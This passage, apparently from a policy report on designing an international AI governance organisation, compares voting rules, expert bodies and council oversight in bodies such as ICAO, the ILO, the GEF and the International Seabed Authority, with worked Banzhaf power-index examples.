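4. ICAO's member states then have a period, usually about three months, to register disapproval. If a majority do so, the standard does not take effect.
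5. Any state that does not fully comply must notify ICAO, which informs the others.

This arrangement is closer than the UN panel to what Huang wants, because experts shape the rules but the governing council still adopts them. A WAICO Council with few engineers could refuse a draft or send it back without having to write its own.

ICAO's disapproval period lets the many states without a seat on its Council object to rules the Council adopts. Every WAICO member has a seat, but such a period could still help states that miss a session. With 38 members, 18 could adopt a rule at a poorly attended meeting. The other 20, a majority of the membership, could then reject it in writing without paying to send a delegation.

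In a post on Völkerrechtsblog, Huang attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to states' duty to report deviations, which lets other states see who deviates. Huang contrasts this with sanctions, but deviating can have practical consequences too. Under the same treaty, states have to recognise one another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. An airline from a country with lower standards may therefore lose access to foreign airports.

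An AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet without a physical presence in their countries. If WAICO copied only the duty to notify, a state might report that it ignored a safety standard and face no consequences. Members would need to penalise deviations, perhaps by agreeing that their public agencies would buy only AI systems that met the standard.

### Votes for employers and workers

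In the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, people from outside government also vote. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Delegates vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government's delegates. Adopting a convention requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

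Suppose 100 states send full delegations and all 400 delegates vote. A convention then needs 267 votes. Governments have 200 votes, and employers and workers have 100 each. Governments and workers can adopt the convention together even if every employer votes against it. Neither the governments alone nor the employers and workers together have enough votes to adopt it. To block it, the employers would need 34 votes from other groups.

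A convention binds only the states that ratify it, so a group that loses the vote can still lobby governments not to ratify it. In 1996, for example, the conference adopted a convention to protect people who work from home, although the employers' group opposed it. Fewer than one in ten member states have ratified it.

Huang's civil society council for WAICO adapts this model. Huang describes the ILO's three groups as having one vote each, but its governments have two. Governments therefore hold half the votes in the ILO but would hold only a third in Huang's council, where AI developers and affected communities could together outvote them. That is tolerable in a council that only gives advice, but governments would be unlikely to accept it in one that made binding rules.

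Choosing the representatives would also be difficult. Where employers and workers have established organisations, the ILO requires governments to choose delegates in agreement with the most representative ones. The people affected by AI include translators who lose work, patients whose doctors use it and loan applicants rejected by a bank's software. No organisation represents them all, so whoever picked their delegates would have a lot of power.

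The developers are easier to identify, but companies in the United States and China make almost all the leading general-purpose models, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted. The United States has not joined WAICO, so Chinese companies could hold most of the developers' seats. This would give China more influence than its single vote in the main Council does. A limit on seats per country, like the UN panel's limit of two members per nationality, would reduce the problem.

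### Whether experts answer to anyone

Critics can object that independent experts influence public decisions but no one can dismiss them. Resolution 79/325 contains no procedure for removing a panel member before the three-year term ends. By Bovens's definition of accountability, the panel explains itself to a forum that can question it, but the questioning is brief and the consequences are weak. At the June briefing, each delegate had three minutes to speak, or five on behalf of a group of states.

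The General Assembly can choose other members when the current terms end in February 2029, and it may reconsider the panel's mandate during a review due to begin in 2027. Funding could affect the panel sooner, because it relies on voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. At the briefing, Bengio asked for more funding for meetings. Donors may therefore have more practical influence over the panel than most of the governments that appointed it, although the resolution requires contributions to be public.

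Defenders of the panel can reply that a general power to dismiss members would defeat the panel's purpose, because governments could use it to remove scientists who reported something unwelcome. They can add that the panel cannot give orders. Both replies are convincing for a body that summarises research, but weaker for an evaluation facility, whose findings could make a company lose much of its business.

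The facility's protocol should therefore distinguish misconduct from unpopular conclusions. The council could have the power to remove an expert who hid a financial interest, for example, but not one whose finding it disliked. An independent tribunal should decide disputed cases, since a government might invent a charge of misconduct.

Honest experts can also be wrong. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio fears that policies based on the panel's report will make it harder to hold those people responsible. The panel's terms of reference do not oblige it to answer such criticism.

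The Oxford proposal would have let 27 governments rewrite the definition, but it would also have let them delete a finding that embarrassed them. Requiring the experts to publish a reasoned reply to serious criticism would be safer, because it would press them to correct mistakes while leaving the decision with them. Britain made a related request in February, when it urged the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

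### Whether companies should vote on their own regulation

AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does. Morse and colleagues think people in the industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and would share more of it at regular meetings. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) goes further and argues that both national regulation and international governance should build on standards to which industry contributes, because the private sector is pioneering AI. This may be practical, but it also suits Microsoft, because those who write the first standards narrow the choices of later regulators.

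The ILO shows that an organisation can give businesses votes without letting them control the result. Employers have only a quarter of the votes, and they face workers who have opposing interests and their own organisations. An AI body would lack a comparable counterweight, at least at first, because the companies would send lawyers and engineers while the affected communities might have only a few volunteers.

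Companies can supply information without having a vote. Morse and colleagues would bar people who work for AI companies, or earn substantial consulting fees from them, from the committee that writes the annual report. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties. A separate industry council would comment on drafts and could add a footnote to the report, but only by unanimous agreement. A civil society council would have the same right.

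This seems a better model for AI than the ILO's, though it would not make companies reveal information they wanted to hide. A company can withhold a bad test result from an advisory council as easily as from a body in which it votes. Only governments could address this, by legally requiring companies to disclose such results.

The UN panel is less strict than the Oxford proposal, since people from the private sector can be full members if they disclose their interests. They still have those interests when they serve in a personal capacity, as Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer did on the earlier UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Someone in that position can be sincere and still see regulation from a company's point of view.

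On a panel of 40 that reviews published research, a few members with ties to AI companies probably do little harm and may correct mistakes about how companies work. A facility that tests individual models should be stricter, and exclude from each evaluation anyone who works for or owns shares in the company under test or one of its competitors.

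## How voting rules distribute power

Experts can draft a standard and companies can comment on it, but in most designs governments still vote on the important decisions. O'Neill and Peleg (2000) observe in *Reconciling Power and Equality* that disputes over those votes recur, with rich states asking for more power because they pay more and poor states appealing to sovereign equality. Both sides tend to argue about how many votes each member should get, but the majority required to pass a decision matters just as much, and a member with 20% of the votes can have exactly as much power as one with 10%.

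### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

The usual way to think about the size of a majority comes from two economists, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who were writing about citizens and their constitutions. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked what voting rule a rational person would choose without knowing who would end up on the winning side. Suppose a group has N members and n of them must agree before it can act. Each member then faces two costs:

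- The external cost, C(n), is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. It falls as n rises and reaches zero when n = N, because anyone can then refuse.
- The decision cost, D(n), is the time and effort that members spend reaching agreement. It rises with n, and very steeply as n approaches N.

The best rule is the n that makes C(n) + D(n) as small as possible.

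If a decision needs only one member's consent (n = 1), any member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to a street and all the taxpayers share the bill. Each resident gets the full benefit of a better street and pays a small part of the cost, so the town repairs far too many streets. A computing consortium that let every member book machine time at the common expense would have the same problem.

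Under unanimity, every member's consent is needed, so any member can hold out for most of the gains. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that this problem shrinks quickly once the rule drops even a little below unanimity, because the others can turn from a stubborn member to another who asks for less. Their example is towns where 20% of the neighbouring owners can block an exception to the planning rules. Getting consent from 80% of the owners is much easier than getting it from all of them. In an organisation of 38 states, an 80% rule would require 31 votes, and no single state could hold up the rest.

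The best size of majority also depends on the decision. When losing a vote could be ruinous, as when a group can redefine its members' property rights, a member may want near-unanimity and accept the delay. A smaller majority is enough for routine services. This supports Huang's idea of different rules for different bodies, and it also supports using different rules within one body. Deciding whether an unreleased AI model must be handed over for testing is closer to the property case, while setting next month's timetable for a shared computer is routine.

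Two of the model's assumptions fit international organisations badly. States can often predict who will lose, as the United States and China could with limits on AI training. The likely losers will want a larger majority than other states, so there may be no single rule that minimises everyone's costs.

Unanimity also protects members only from the group's actions, not from its failure to act. If one government vetoes a limit on dangerous training, all the others still bear the risk. Buchanan and Tullock would count this missed agreement as a decision cost, but for AI it could easily be the largest cost. In *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, Glassmann and Sauermann (2012) ran a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, and found that majority rule can leave the group better off than unanimity. A laboratory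 game is very different from a treaty negotiation, but the result undercuts the claim that unanimity is the ideal and majority rule only a substitute with lower decision costs.

### Applying the trade-off to states

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, see the same difficulty in bodies made up of governments. A voting system should allow efficient decisions and protect members' legitimate interests, and they think every major system in use is unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this more to how hard such a system is to design than to great powers or weak international law.

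Posner and Sykes, whose version Forethought summarises, call the cost of being outvoted an "exploitation cost". They also consider how much members' interests differ and how much members care about the future. States with similar interests should accept smaller majorities, because the winners will seldom want something that badly hurts the losers. So should patient states, presumably because they can lose a vote today and expect to win others later. Posner and Sykes expect rich states to be more patient, and therefore predict that groups of rich states will use smaller majorities than poor or mixed groups.

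WAICO fits this prediction reasonably well. Its signatories range from China to Lesotho, and it requires a two-thirds majority where many UN bodies require only a simple majority. The draft treaty that would give both the United States and China a veto fits even better, because few pairs of states have more to fear from each other's decisions.

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. About 45% used majority voting and 35% unanimity, according to Forethought, and most of the rest weighted their votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. States might well therefore choose unanimity for a small facility that tests AI models for military dangers. This would be unfortunate, because the government whose company built a model could then block a finding that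 the model is dangerous.

Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes on each question at a price equal to the square of the number they want. One vote costs one credit, three cost nine and ten cost 100. A state that cares intensely about a decision can therefore outvote several that hardly care, but it uses up its credits fast. Posner and Sykes concede that governments may not adopt such an unusual system soon. If states had to buy votes with real money, the system would favour rich states, so poor states would presumably insist on equal budgets of credits.

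### Counting power with the Banzhaf index

Whatever majority the founders choose, they should work out how much power it gives each member. A common measure is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, though Lionel Penrose invented it first, in 1946. A coalition is any group of members who vote yes, and a member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

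In a hypothetical computing body with five members, A has 45 votes, B has 20, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each. The members can form 32 coalitions, including the one in which nobody votes yes.

Suppose first that a proposal needs 51 votes. A needs six more, so it can win with any partner. The other four members can join A in 15 different combinations, all of which win. Without A, the others win only if all four vote together, with 55 votes. There are 16 winning coalitions in all.

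- A is critical in 14 of them. The exceptions are the coalition of B, C, D and E, which does not include A, and the coalition of all five, which would still have 55 votes if A left.
- B is critical in two: the pair A and B, and the coalition of B, C, D and E.
- C, D and E are each critical in two coalitions for the same reason.

The total is 14 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22. A therefore has 14/22 of the power, or 64%, and each of the others has 2/22, or 9%. B has twice as many votes as D but the same power.

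Now raise the quota to 67. The others have only 55 votes between them, so nothing can pass without A. There are ten winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 75 | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 75 | A, B, E |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C, D |
| A, C, E | 70 | A, C, E |
| A, B, C, D | 90 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 90 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A, B |
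| A, C, D, E | 80 | A, C |
| All five | 100 | A |

A is critical ten times, B and C four times each, and D and E twice each. The total is again 22, so the shares are 45%, 18%, 18%, 9% and 9%.

A third possible rule requires 51 votes from at least three members, so A needs two partners instead of one. There are 12 winning coalitions: A with any two of the others (six), any three (four) or all four (one), and the other four without A (one). A is critical in ten of these. Each of the others is critical in four: the three in which it joins A and one more member, and the one without A. Members are therefore critical 10 + 4 × 4 = 26 times in total.

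| | Votes | Power at 51 votes | Power at 67 votes | Power at 51 votes from three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 64% | 45% | 38% |
| B | 20 | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| C | 15 | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| D | 10 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| E | 10 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Winning coalitions out of 32 | | 16 | 10 | 12 |

A's share falls from 64% to 45% even though it gains a veto, because the index combines the power to pass proposals with the power to stop them. At 67 votes, A can block any proposal but needs more support to pass one. A government that mainly wants to prevent unwelcome decisions would prefer this rule despite its lower score. Raising the quota by five votes, to 56, would be enough to give A a veto, because the other four could no longer win without it.

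The number of winning coalitions is a rough guide to how easily decisions pass, since fewer coalitions make a rule harder to satisfy. By that measure, requiring three members makes decisions easier than a quota of 67 does, and it gives no member a veto. It seems the best of these rules for a body that needs A's money but does not want A to run it. However, B might reasonably object that, if votes follow contributions, it pays twice as much as D for the same power. B would then have little reason to keep doing so unless it also got more computing time.

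These results do not depend much on the choice of index. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member turns a coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time. At a quota of 51, it gives A 60% of the power and the others 10% each. Real bodies show similar gaps between votes and power. Under ITER's draft rules for construction, Europe would have a third of the votes and about 38% of the power on the Banzhaf index.

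### Double majorities in practice

A double majority counts money and membership separately instead of combining them in a single number of votes. The best-known example is the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds projects in developing countries that benefit the global environment, such as protecting biodiversity.

The GEF began in 1991 as a pilot programme that the World Bank dominated. Developing countries called for more democratic decisions, and in 1994 a new founding text replaced the bank's weighted voting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 February 2024* (2024). Developing countries had more bargaining power in the GEF than at the bank. Rich countries could not protect biodiversity in the South without the cooperation of the governments there, as Jakobeit explains in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (2004). It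 isn't obvious that poor countries have anything comparable to offer an AI organisation, except perhaps their agreement not to host unregulated data centres.

GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) provides for a Council of 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most represent groups of countries and may cast each country's vote separately. If the Council cannot reach consensus, any member may demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs support from 60% of all participating countries and from countries that have provided 60% of all contributions.

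A group with just over 40% of either the countries or the contributions can therefore block a proposal. Both percentages are shares of the full totals, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. At WAICO, by contrast, abstentions will probably make a proposal easier to pass.

When it weights votes, the GEF counts all the money each country has given since the pilot programme. A country that gave generously in the 1990s keeps its voting weight even if it has since stopped paying, while a new donor needs years to catch up. Donors may like having their past gifts count, but this would be a bad rule for a computing body, since machines that members bought ten years ago would be nearly worthless. Counting only the last few years' contributions would work better.

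A double majority can also still leave a very large contributor with a veto. If the invented computing body copied the GEF's rule, a proposal would need the support of three of the five members and 60 of the 100 votes. The four smaller members have only 55 votes between them, so A would have a veto and about 48% of the power. At the GEF, the 60% rule prevents a single donor from having a veto only as long as no donor has given more than 40% of the money.

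The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, divides voting power between groups of countries rather than by financial contribution. Its governing committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, according to *Executive Committee* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The committee's terms of reference, published by UNEP, require consensus where possible. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group.

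If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. A proposal backed by seven donors and three recipients would therefore fail despite having ten votes. Four members of the same group can block a decision, whereas it would take five members without the group rule. Each donor on the committee has one vote, however much it contributes.

This design would suit an AI body in which some members mainly supply computing power and others mainly use it, but the founders would have to decide who belongs in which group. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol but would probably be the largest supplier in WAICO. If it were grouped with the users, the group majority would protect the other users much less.

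Introducing a double majority after an organisation is founded is difficult. Jakobeit wanted the World Bank to try one for two years on projects and staffing, and to leave finance and strategy under the existing rules. A permanent change would have required amending the bank's founding articles, which the United States could block alone.

### What the index leaves out

The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, but governments have regular allies. Suppose that B, C and D in the invented body always vote together. Together they have 45 votes, the same as A, and E has ten. At a quota of 51, any two of the three sides can win, so each has a third of the power, even though E has only a tenth of the votes. If E also joined the bloc, A would have no power.

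The EU can vote as a bloc like this. Schouten and colleagues point out that under some treaties one EU delegate can cast up to 27 votes, even when the member states are absent. But its members don't always agree. Before the EU took over negotiations on a treaty to help blind people get accessible books, Britain (then a member) was an early supporter, while several northern European members opposed it. A calculation that treated the EU as one voter would have been wrong about that treaty.

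The index also leaves out bargaining. A could offer D extra computing time for its vote, and D would have much less to offer in return. Votes are also worth more to governments that can prepare for meetings. Jakobeit found that not all GEF Council members from developing countries had the expertise or interest to use their influence, and noted that important choices are often settled before members meet to discuss a proposal.

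The threat to leave may be the most serious omission. If A paid 45% of the computing body's budget, its departure would leave the others with a half-empty data centre. They would probably give way to A on many votes they could win, so A's real influence could be well above 38%, even under the rule that requires three members.

Weak states can also leave, but they use this right differently. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where they need unanimity. The researchers see the clauses as insurance that makes weak states willing to join an organisation that might later act against their interests.

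For these reasons, the index is a poor predictor of who will win particular disputes. It is most useful for checking a draft rule for unintended vetoes and for members whose extra votes give them no additional power.

### How often organisations vote

Counting coalitions also greatly overstates deadlock. The Multilateral Fund's 14 members can form 16,384 coalitions, but only 1,401 satisfy the rule for a formal vote, so about 9% of proposals would pass if members voted at random. According to Jakobeit, however, consensus was still the norm there in 2004, and the fears both sides had voiced before the fund began had largely faded. The 9% figure is too low because the members wanted many of the same things.

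Jakobeit reports that the GEF Council took no formal votes in its first ten years. The voting procedure was deliberately cumbersome, with written motions circulated in advance. The Council still decided by consensus in 2025, according to BES-Net's *69th GEF Council Meeting* (2025).

The same is true of much larger organisations. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, found that the UN General Assembly adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote. The formal rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires only a simple majority, but a 2002 study she cites found that no votes had taken place. The chair of the IMF's board normally judges the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote.

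The meaning of consensus varies slightly between organisations. At the WTO, a member's silence counts as agreement, while in the UN General Assembly an abstention can be enough to force a recorded vote. In 1992, for example, a resolution on a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency passed by 146 votes to none, with five states abstaining. The share of decisions taken by consensus is therefore hard to compare between organisations. It also leaves out proposals that governments dropped because they expected to lose, so a high share does not prove that the members agree.

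Lockwood Payton argues that voting rules matter even in organisations that seldom vote, because states bargain in "the shadow of the vote": everyone knows roughly who would win, and the losers settle for what they can get. In the invented computing body, suppose that A, D and E want to buy a new machine, and B and C object. The three supporters have 65 votes. At a quota of 51 they could win a vote, so B and C may as well join the consensus in return for a small favour. At a quota of 67 they could not, and B or C could demand a real change to the plan, though the minutes would record a consensus in both cases.

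Lockwood Payton also argues that the states most likely to be outvoted push for consensus procedures, however powerful they are. This would explain why a great power might want consensus in a body with equal votes, while poor countries want it in one where votes depend on financial contributions. If she is right, the founders of an AI body should expect pressure for consensus whichever voting rule they choose.

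They should therefore decide who can end the search for consensus, which WAICO's Agreement leaves open. The UN conference that negotiated the law of the sea could vote on the text only after a two-thirds majority had declared that efforts to reach consensus had failed. At the GEF, any Council member can demand a vote once all practicable efforts have failed. The law of the sea procedure would let 13 of 38 WAICO members keep a proposal under discussion indefinitely without voting against it. The GEF's rule is safer for a body that must respond quickly to a dangerous model. Ideally, it would also set a fixed number of days after which any member can call the vote.

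## How a council controls a body it has created

Winning votes in a council achieves little if the council has delegated the decision to another body and cannot take it back. Two early opinions from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out how far a parent organisation can bind itself and how far its founding treaty binds it.

### A tribunal that bound its creator

In 1953 the UN Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to compensate dismissed staff in eleven cases. The staff were Americans who had refused to answer US investigators' questions about communism. They had won their cases in the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the Assembly had created in 1949 to hear staff disputes. Several governments, including the United States, did not want to pay, so the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse.

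The answer in the International Court of Justice's *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) was no, by nine votes to three. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. The Tribunal was a real court. Its judgments were "final and without appeal", and it could order the Secretary-General to reverse a dismissal. The Assembly could remove a member only if all the other members thought that person unsuitable.
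2. A court's judgment binds the parties. The employer was the UN as a whole, so the judgment bound all its organs, including the Assembly.
3. The Assembly had the power to create such a court, although the UN Charter does not mention one. The UN is immune from national courts, so its staff would otherwise have had no independent remedy.

Some governments argued that the Assembly could withhold the money because it controls the budget. The Court replied that part of any budget pays for obligations the UN has already incurred, which the Assembly has to honour. Other governments thought that a subordinate body could never bind its creator, but the Court pointed out that parliaments regularly create courts that bind them. It added that the Assembly had not delegated one of its own functions, because it could make rules for staff but could not judge individual cases.

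The Assembly kept the power to abolish the Tribunal, rewrite its statute or provide for review of future judgments. It added a review procedure in 1955 and replaced the Tribunal with a two-court system in 2009.

An AI organisation could divide power in the same way. Suppose an evaluation facility wrongly suspends a company from its testing programme, and a tribunal awards the company compensation. The council would have to pay, but it could change the rules for future cases. The opinion is less helpful for a computing consortium, which would do work the council could do itself and would not issue judgments. The Court said that whether the Assembly was bound by the Tribunal's awards depended on what the Assembly had intended and what functions it had given the Tribunal. A council that wants the final decision on who gets computing time should therefore reserve that power in the consortium's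 protocol.

### A committee with the wrong members

The second opinion concerned who may sit on a subsidiary body. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, had a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states. It was influential because IMCO's Council could consider a safety question only after hearing the committee's views. The Assembly elected the 14 members, but the treaty required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

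In January 1959 the Assembly had a list of members ranked by registered shipping tonnage. Liberia was third and Panama eighth, largely because foreign owners registered ships there to save money. According to the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the Assembly rejected Liberia for the committee by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9. Britain argued that ships should count only if they really belonged to the country, and that neither state could contribute much to safety at sea. The United States replied that the treaty called for the eight largest fleets, and that the two states together had 15% of the world's active tonnage.

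The International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had broken the treaty. It reasoned that the guarantee of eight seats for the countries with the largest fleets would be worthless if "elected" meant that the Assembly could choose freely. The judges measured fleets by registered tonnage because this test was practical, certain and easy to apply.

IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961) records that in April 1961 the Assembly dissolved the committee, confirmed the measures it had taken, and decided to form a new one in line with the Court's reading of the treaty. The new committee included Liberia but not Panama, presumably because Panama's fleet no longer ranked among the top eight. In September 1965 the Assembly adopted an amendment to enlarge the committee and change how the Assembly elected it, in a resolution that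 the Marine Mammal Commission reprinted.

A majority therefore cannot override a condition in its own treaty by vote, even when the condition produces an odd result. The same dispute could easily arise over AI. If a protocol reserved seats for the members with the most computing power, a country full of foreign-owned data centres would be in Liberia's position, and its rivals would want to count only the chips owned by that country's companies. The founders should choose the measure and the source of the figures before they know who will benefit. They should also specify whether a wrongly composed body's past decisions stand, because otherwise companies could challenge two years of test results.

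WAICO could not ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on such a dispute. Only UN organs and agencies authorised by the UN Charter or the General Assembly may request one, and WAICO is outside the UN system. Unless WAICO's members agree on arbitration or a tribunal, the Council will judge for itself whether it has followed the organisation's treaty.

### Principals, agents and kinds of accountability

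Economists and political scientists analyse such relationships with principal-agent theory, in which a principal (here the council) gives a task to an agent (here the subsidiary body). The agent usually knows more about the task and may have other aims, such as a larger budget or fewer arguments with powerful companies. The principal can choose the agent carefully, monitor its work, and reward or punish it. These controls take time and money, so a sensible principal tolerates small departures from its wishes.

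A council can struggle to control a body it has created because its many member governments disagree. The body needs only enough support among them to block action against it. At WAICO, a computing consortium might win over the necessary 13 of 38 governments by giving them generous allocations of computing time.

The theory fits some bodies poorly. A council may create a court or a scientific panel because it wants a body that will not take orders. Scholars often call such a body a trustee, and judge it by whether it keeps to its mandate rather than whether it pleases the council. The Administrative Tribunal was a trustee. An evaluation facility would have to be an agent when it spends money or sets priorities, and a trustee when it reports test results. Its protocol should separate these tasks, because the controls that suit spending and priority-setting would corrupt the reporting of results.

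A council mainly relies on three of the seven kinds of accountability that Grant and Keohane list. Under hierarchical accountability, superiors can dismiss or discipline subordinates. Under supervisory accountability, one organisation oversees another. Under fiscal accountability, funders can demand reports and withhold money. The other four kinds are legal accountability to courts, market accountability to customers and investors, peer accountability to similar organisations, and accountability to the public through reputation.

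These four are useful when a council is divided, because applying them doesn't require winning a council vote. For example, other laboratories could try to reproduce the evaluation facility's results and publish any they could not reproduce. But each can also push a body in the wrong direction. A facility that depended on companies choosing to use it might make its tests easier so that they keep using it.

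### The means of control and how they fail

A written mandate is the easiest control to set up, but the body has to interpret it every day. Arsanjani concludes in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* that outside checks on how international organisations interpret their own founding treaties are in practice absent or ineffective. An interpretation that most members accept can prevail even if some object, and may amount to an informal amendment. Organisations have been more careful with provisions that specifically limit their powers. A clause forbidding the evaluation facility to keep copies of models after testing would therefore probably work better than a general duty to respect confidentiality.

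Reserved powers keep the largest decisions with the council, but many small decisions can have the same effect as a large one. If a consortium may choose its own building, chips and electricity supplier, the council may later have to approve a budget that it can hardly change. Bodies can also create further bodies. Klabbers and Morich note that conferences of treaty parties may set up their own executive boards, compliance bodies and scientific committees. The council should therefore also reserve decisions on creating subsidiary bodies and on any contract above a certain size or length.

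A council may have little choice over whom it appoints. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes how the Council of the International Seabed Authority filled two vacancies on its expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission. Each new member, one Namibian and one South Korean, had the same nationality as the person they replaced. If governments treat seats as theirs to fill, the Council can do little to select for skill or independence. Governments can also misuse the power to appoint, as the United States did when it disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to fill its vacancies.

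A council needs to be able to remove managers more easily than judges or evaluators. Members of the UN Administrative Tribunal could be removed only if the other members agreed unanimously. This rule protected judges well, but it would also have let a close-knit group shield a poor colleague.

Budget control is weakest after a body has signed contracts, as the 1954 opinion implies. It also weakens when the body earns its own income. Klabbers and Morich give the example of the World Intellectual Property Organization, which gets most of its money by selling its services. A consortium that sold computing time could likewise become less vulnerable to a council's threat to cut its funds. The council could require approval for spending this income as well as members' contributions.

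A council often takes note of a report without judging it. In July 2026, for example, the Seabed Authority's Council "took note" of reports on exploration contracts, national laws and the implementation of its own decisions. Sissel Eriksen, chair of the Legal and Technical Commission, gave a more informative report. Eriksen said that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily, but that many had spent far less than they had projected and some had answered the Commission's questions inadequately or not at all. Eriksen also stressed that the Commission needed enough support to handle its growing workload.

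The Council learns about contractors largely from the Commission, which relies heavily on the contractors' annual reports. Audits can reduce this reliance on self-reporting because auditors inspect the records themselves. But a financial auditor would not notice a badly designed AI test, so an evaluation facility would also need technical reviewers who could repeat a sample of its tests.

Requiring a council to approve decisions in advance gives it firm control, but it is slow, and it would let governments suppress a test result they disliked. Letting the council override decisions afterwards is faster, but members have to notice the problem and assemble a majority while the decision is already having effects. Some decisions also cannot be undone. A council could withdraw a finding that a model was dangerous, but customers would already have read it. And if a body is founded on its own treaty,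 as some FAO bodies are, the council may be able to override its decisions only where that treaty allows it.

An expiry date forces the council to review the body, and it puts the burden of making the case on those who want the body to continue. But renewal can become a formality, and a minority large enough to block it can use the deadline as a threat. Staff might leave early, and suppliers might charge more for the risk. It would be safer to let particular powers expire, such as the power to admit outside users, and leave the body in place.

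### Seabed mining: a plan passes unless the Council rejects it

The Seabed Authority shows how far a rule on approval can shift power to an expert body. Its Assembly includes all the members and elects a Council of 36 states, which elects the 41 members of the Legal and Technical Commission. Under the 1994 agreement that revised the Authority's rules, an application to mine goes through these steps:

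1. The Commission reviews the plan. If its members vote, a simple majority of those present and voting decides.
2. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless it votes to reject it. Rejection requires two-thirds of the Council's members present and voting, including a majority in each of its chambers.
3. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, the plan passes automatically. The period is normally 60 days, though the Council can allow longer.

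The chambers are groups with different interests. Three have four members each: major consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. The fourth consists of the developing countries that hold the Council's other seats.

Suppose all 36 states vote and two of the four members of the investors' chamber support a plan. The plan passes even if the other 34 states vote to reject it, because a two-two split in that chamber is not a majority for rejection. If the two supporters abstained, the other two would be a majority for rejection in the chamber, because abstentions don't count.

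The position is very different if the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation.

| | Commission recommends approval | Commission recommends rejection, or makes no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | The plan passes | The plan does not pass |
| What the Council must vote for to change this | Rejection, by 24 of 36 votes and a majority in every chamber | Approval, by 24 of 36 votes, with no chamber's majority opposed |
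| Fewest votes that can block such a decision in a four-member chamber | Two | Three |

(The table assumes that every state votes.)

The Commission's recommendation therefore matters more than most votes in the Council. If every member voted, 21 experts and two governments could prevail over 34 governments. The original 1982 convention made it even harder to reject a recommended plan. If a member's objection survived conciliation, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus, not counting any state that had applied or sponsored the application.

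This protection makes it very hard for governments to block a mining plan, whether their reasons are good or bad. There is a reasonable argument for it, since a company may spend many years and a lot of money exploring the seabed, and governments that export the same minerals have an obvious motive to keep out a competitor. But the protection also applies when governments object to deep-sea mining itself. That is a political question, and the Commission's expertise is in judging whether a plan meets the rules. By the end of the July 2026 session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause.

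An AI organisation that copied this rule for licensing advanced models would have the same problem. Two friendly governments in a small chamber of developers could protect a licence that almost every other member thought too dangerous.

### The dispute over mining reaches a court

The voting rule became a pressing issue in 2021, when Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, triggered a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. If the Council missed the deadline, it would have to consider an application anyway. It missed the deadline in July 2023. Governments disagreed about whether a plan could then pass by default without finished rules. The Council stated that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were finished, but it did not change the 1994 voting rule.

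The Council again failed to finish the rules in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Delegates were still discussing what should be in place before they considered a first mining plan, so the 60-day rule had not yet determined the outcome of one.

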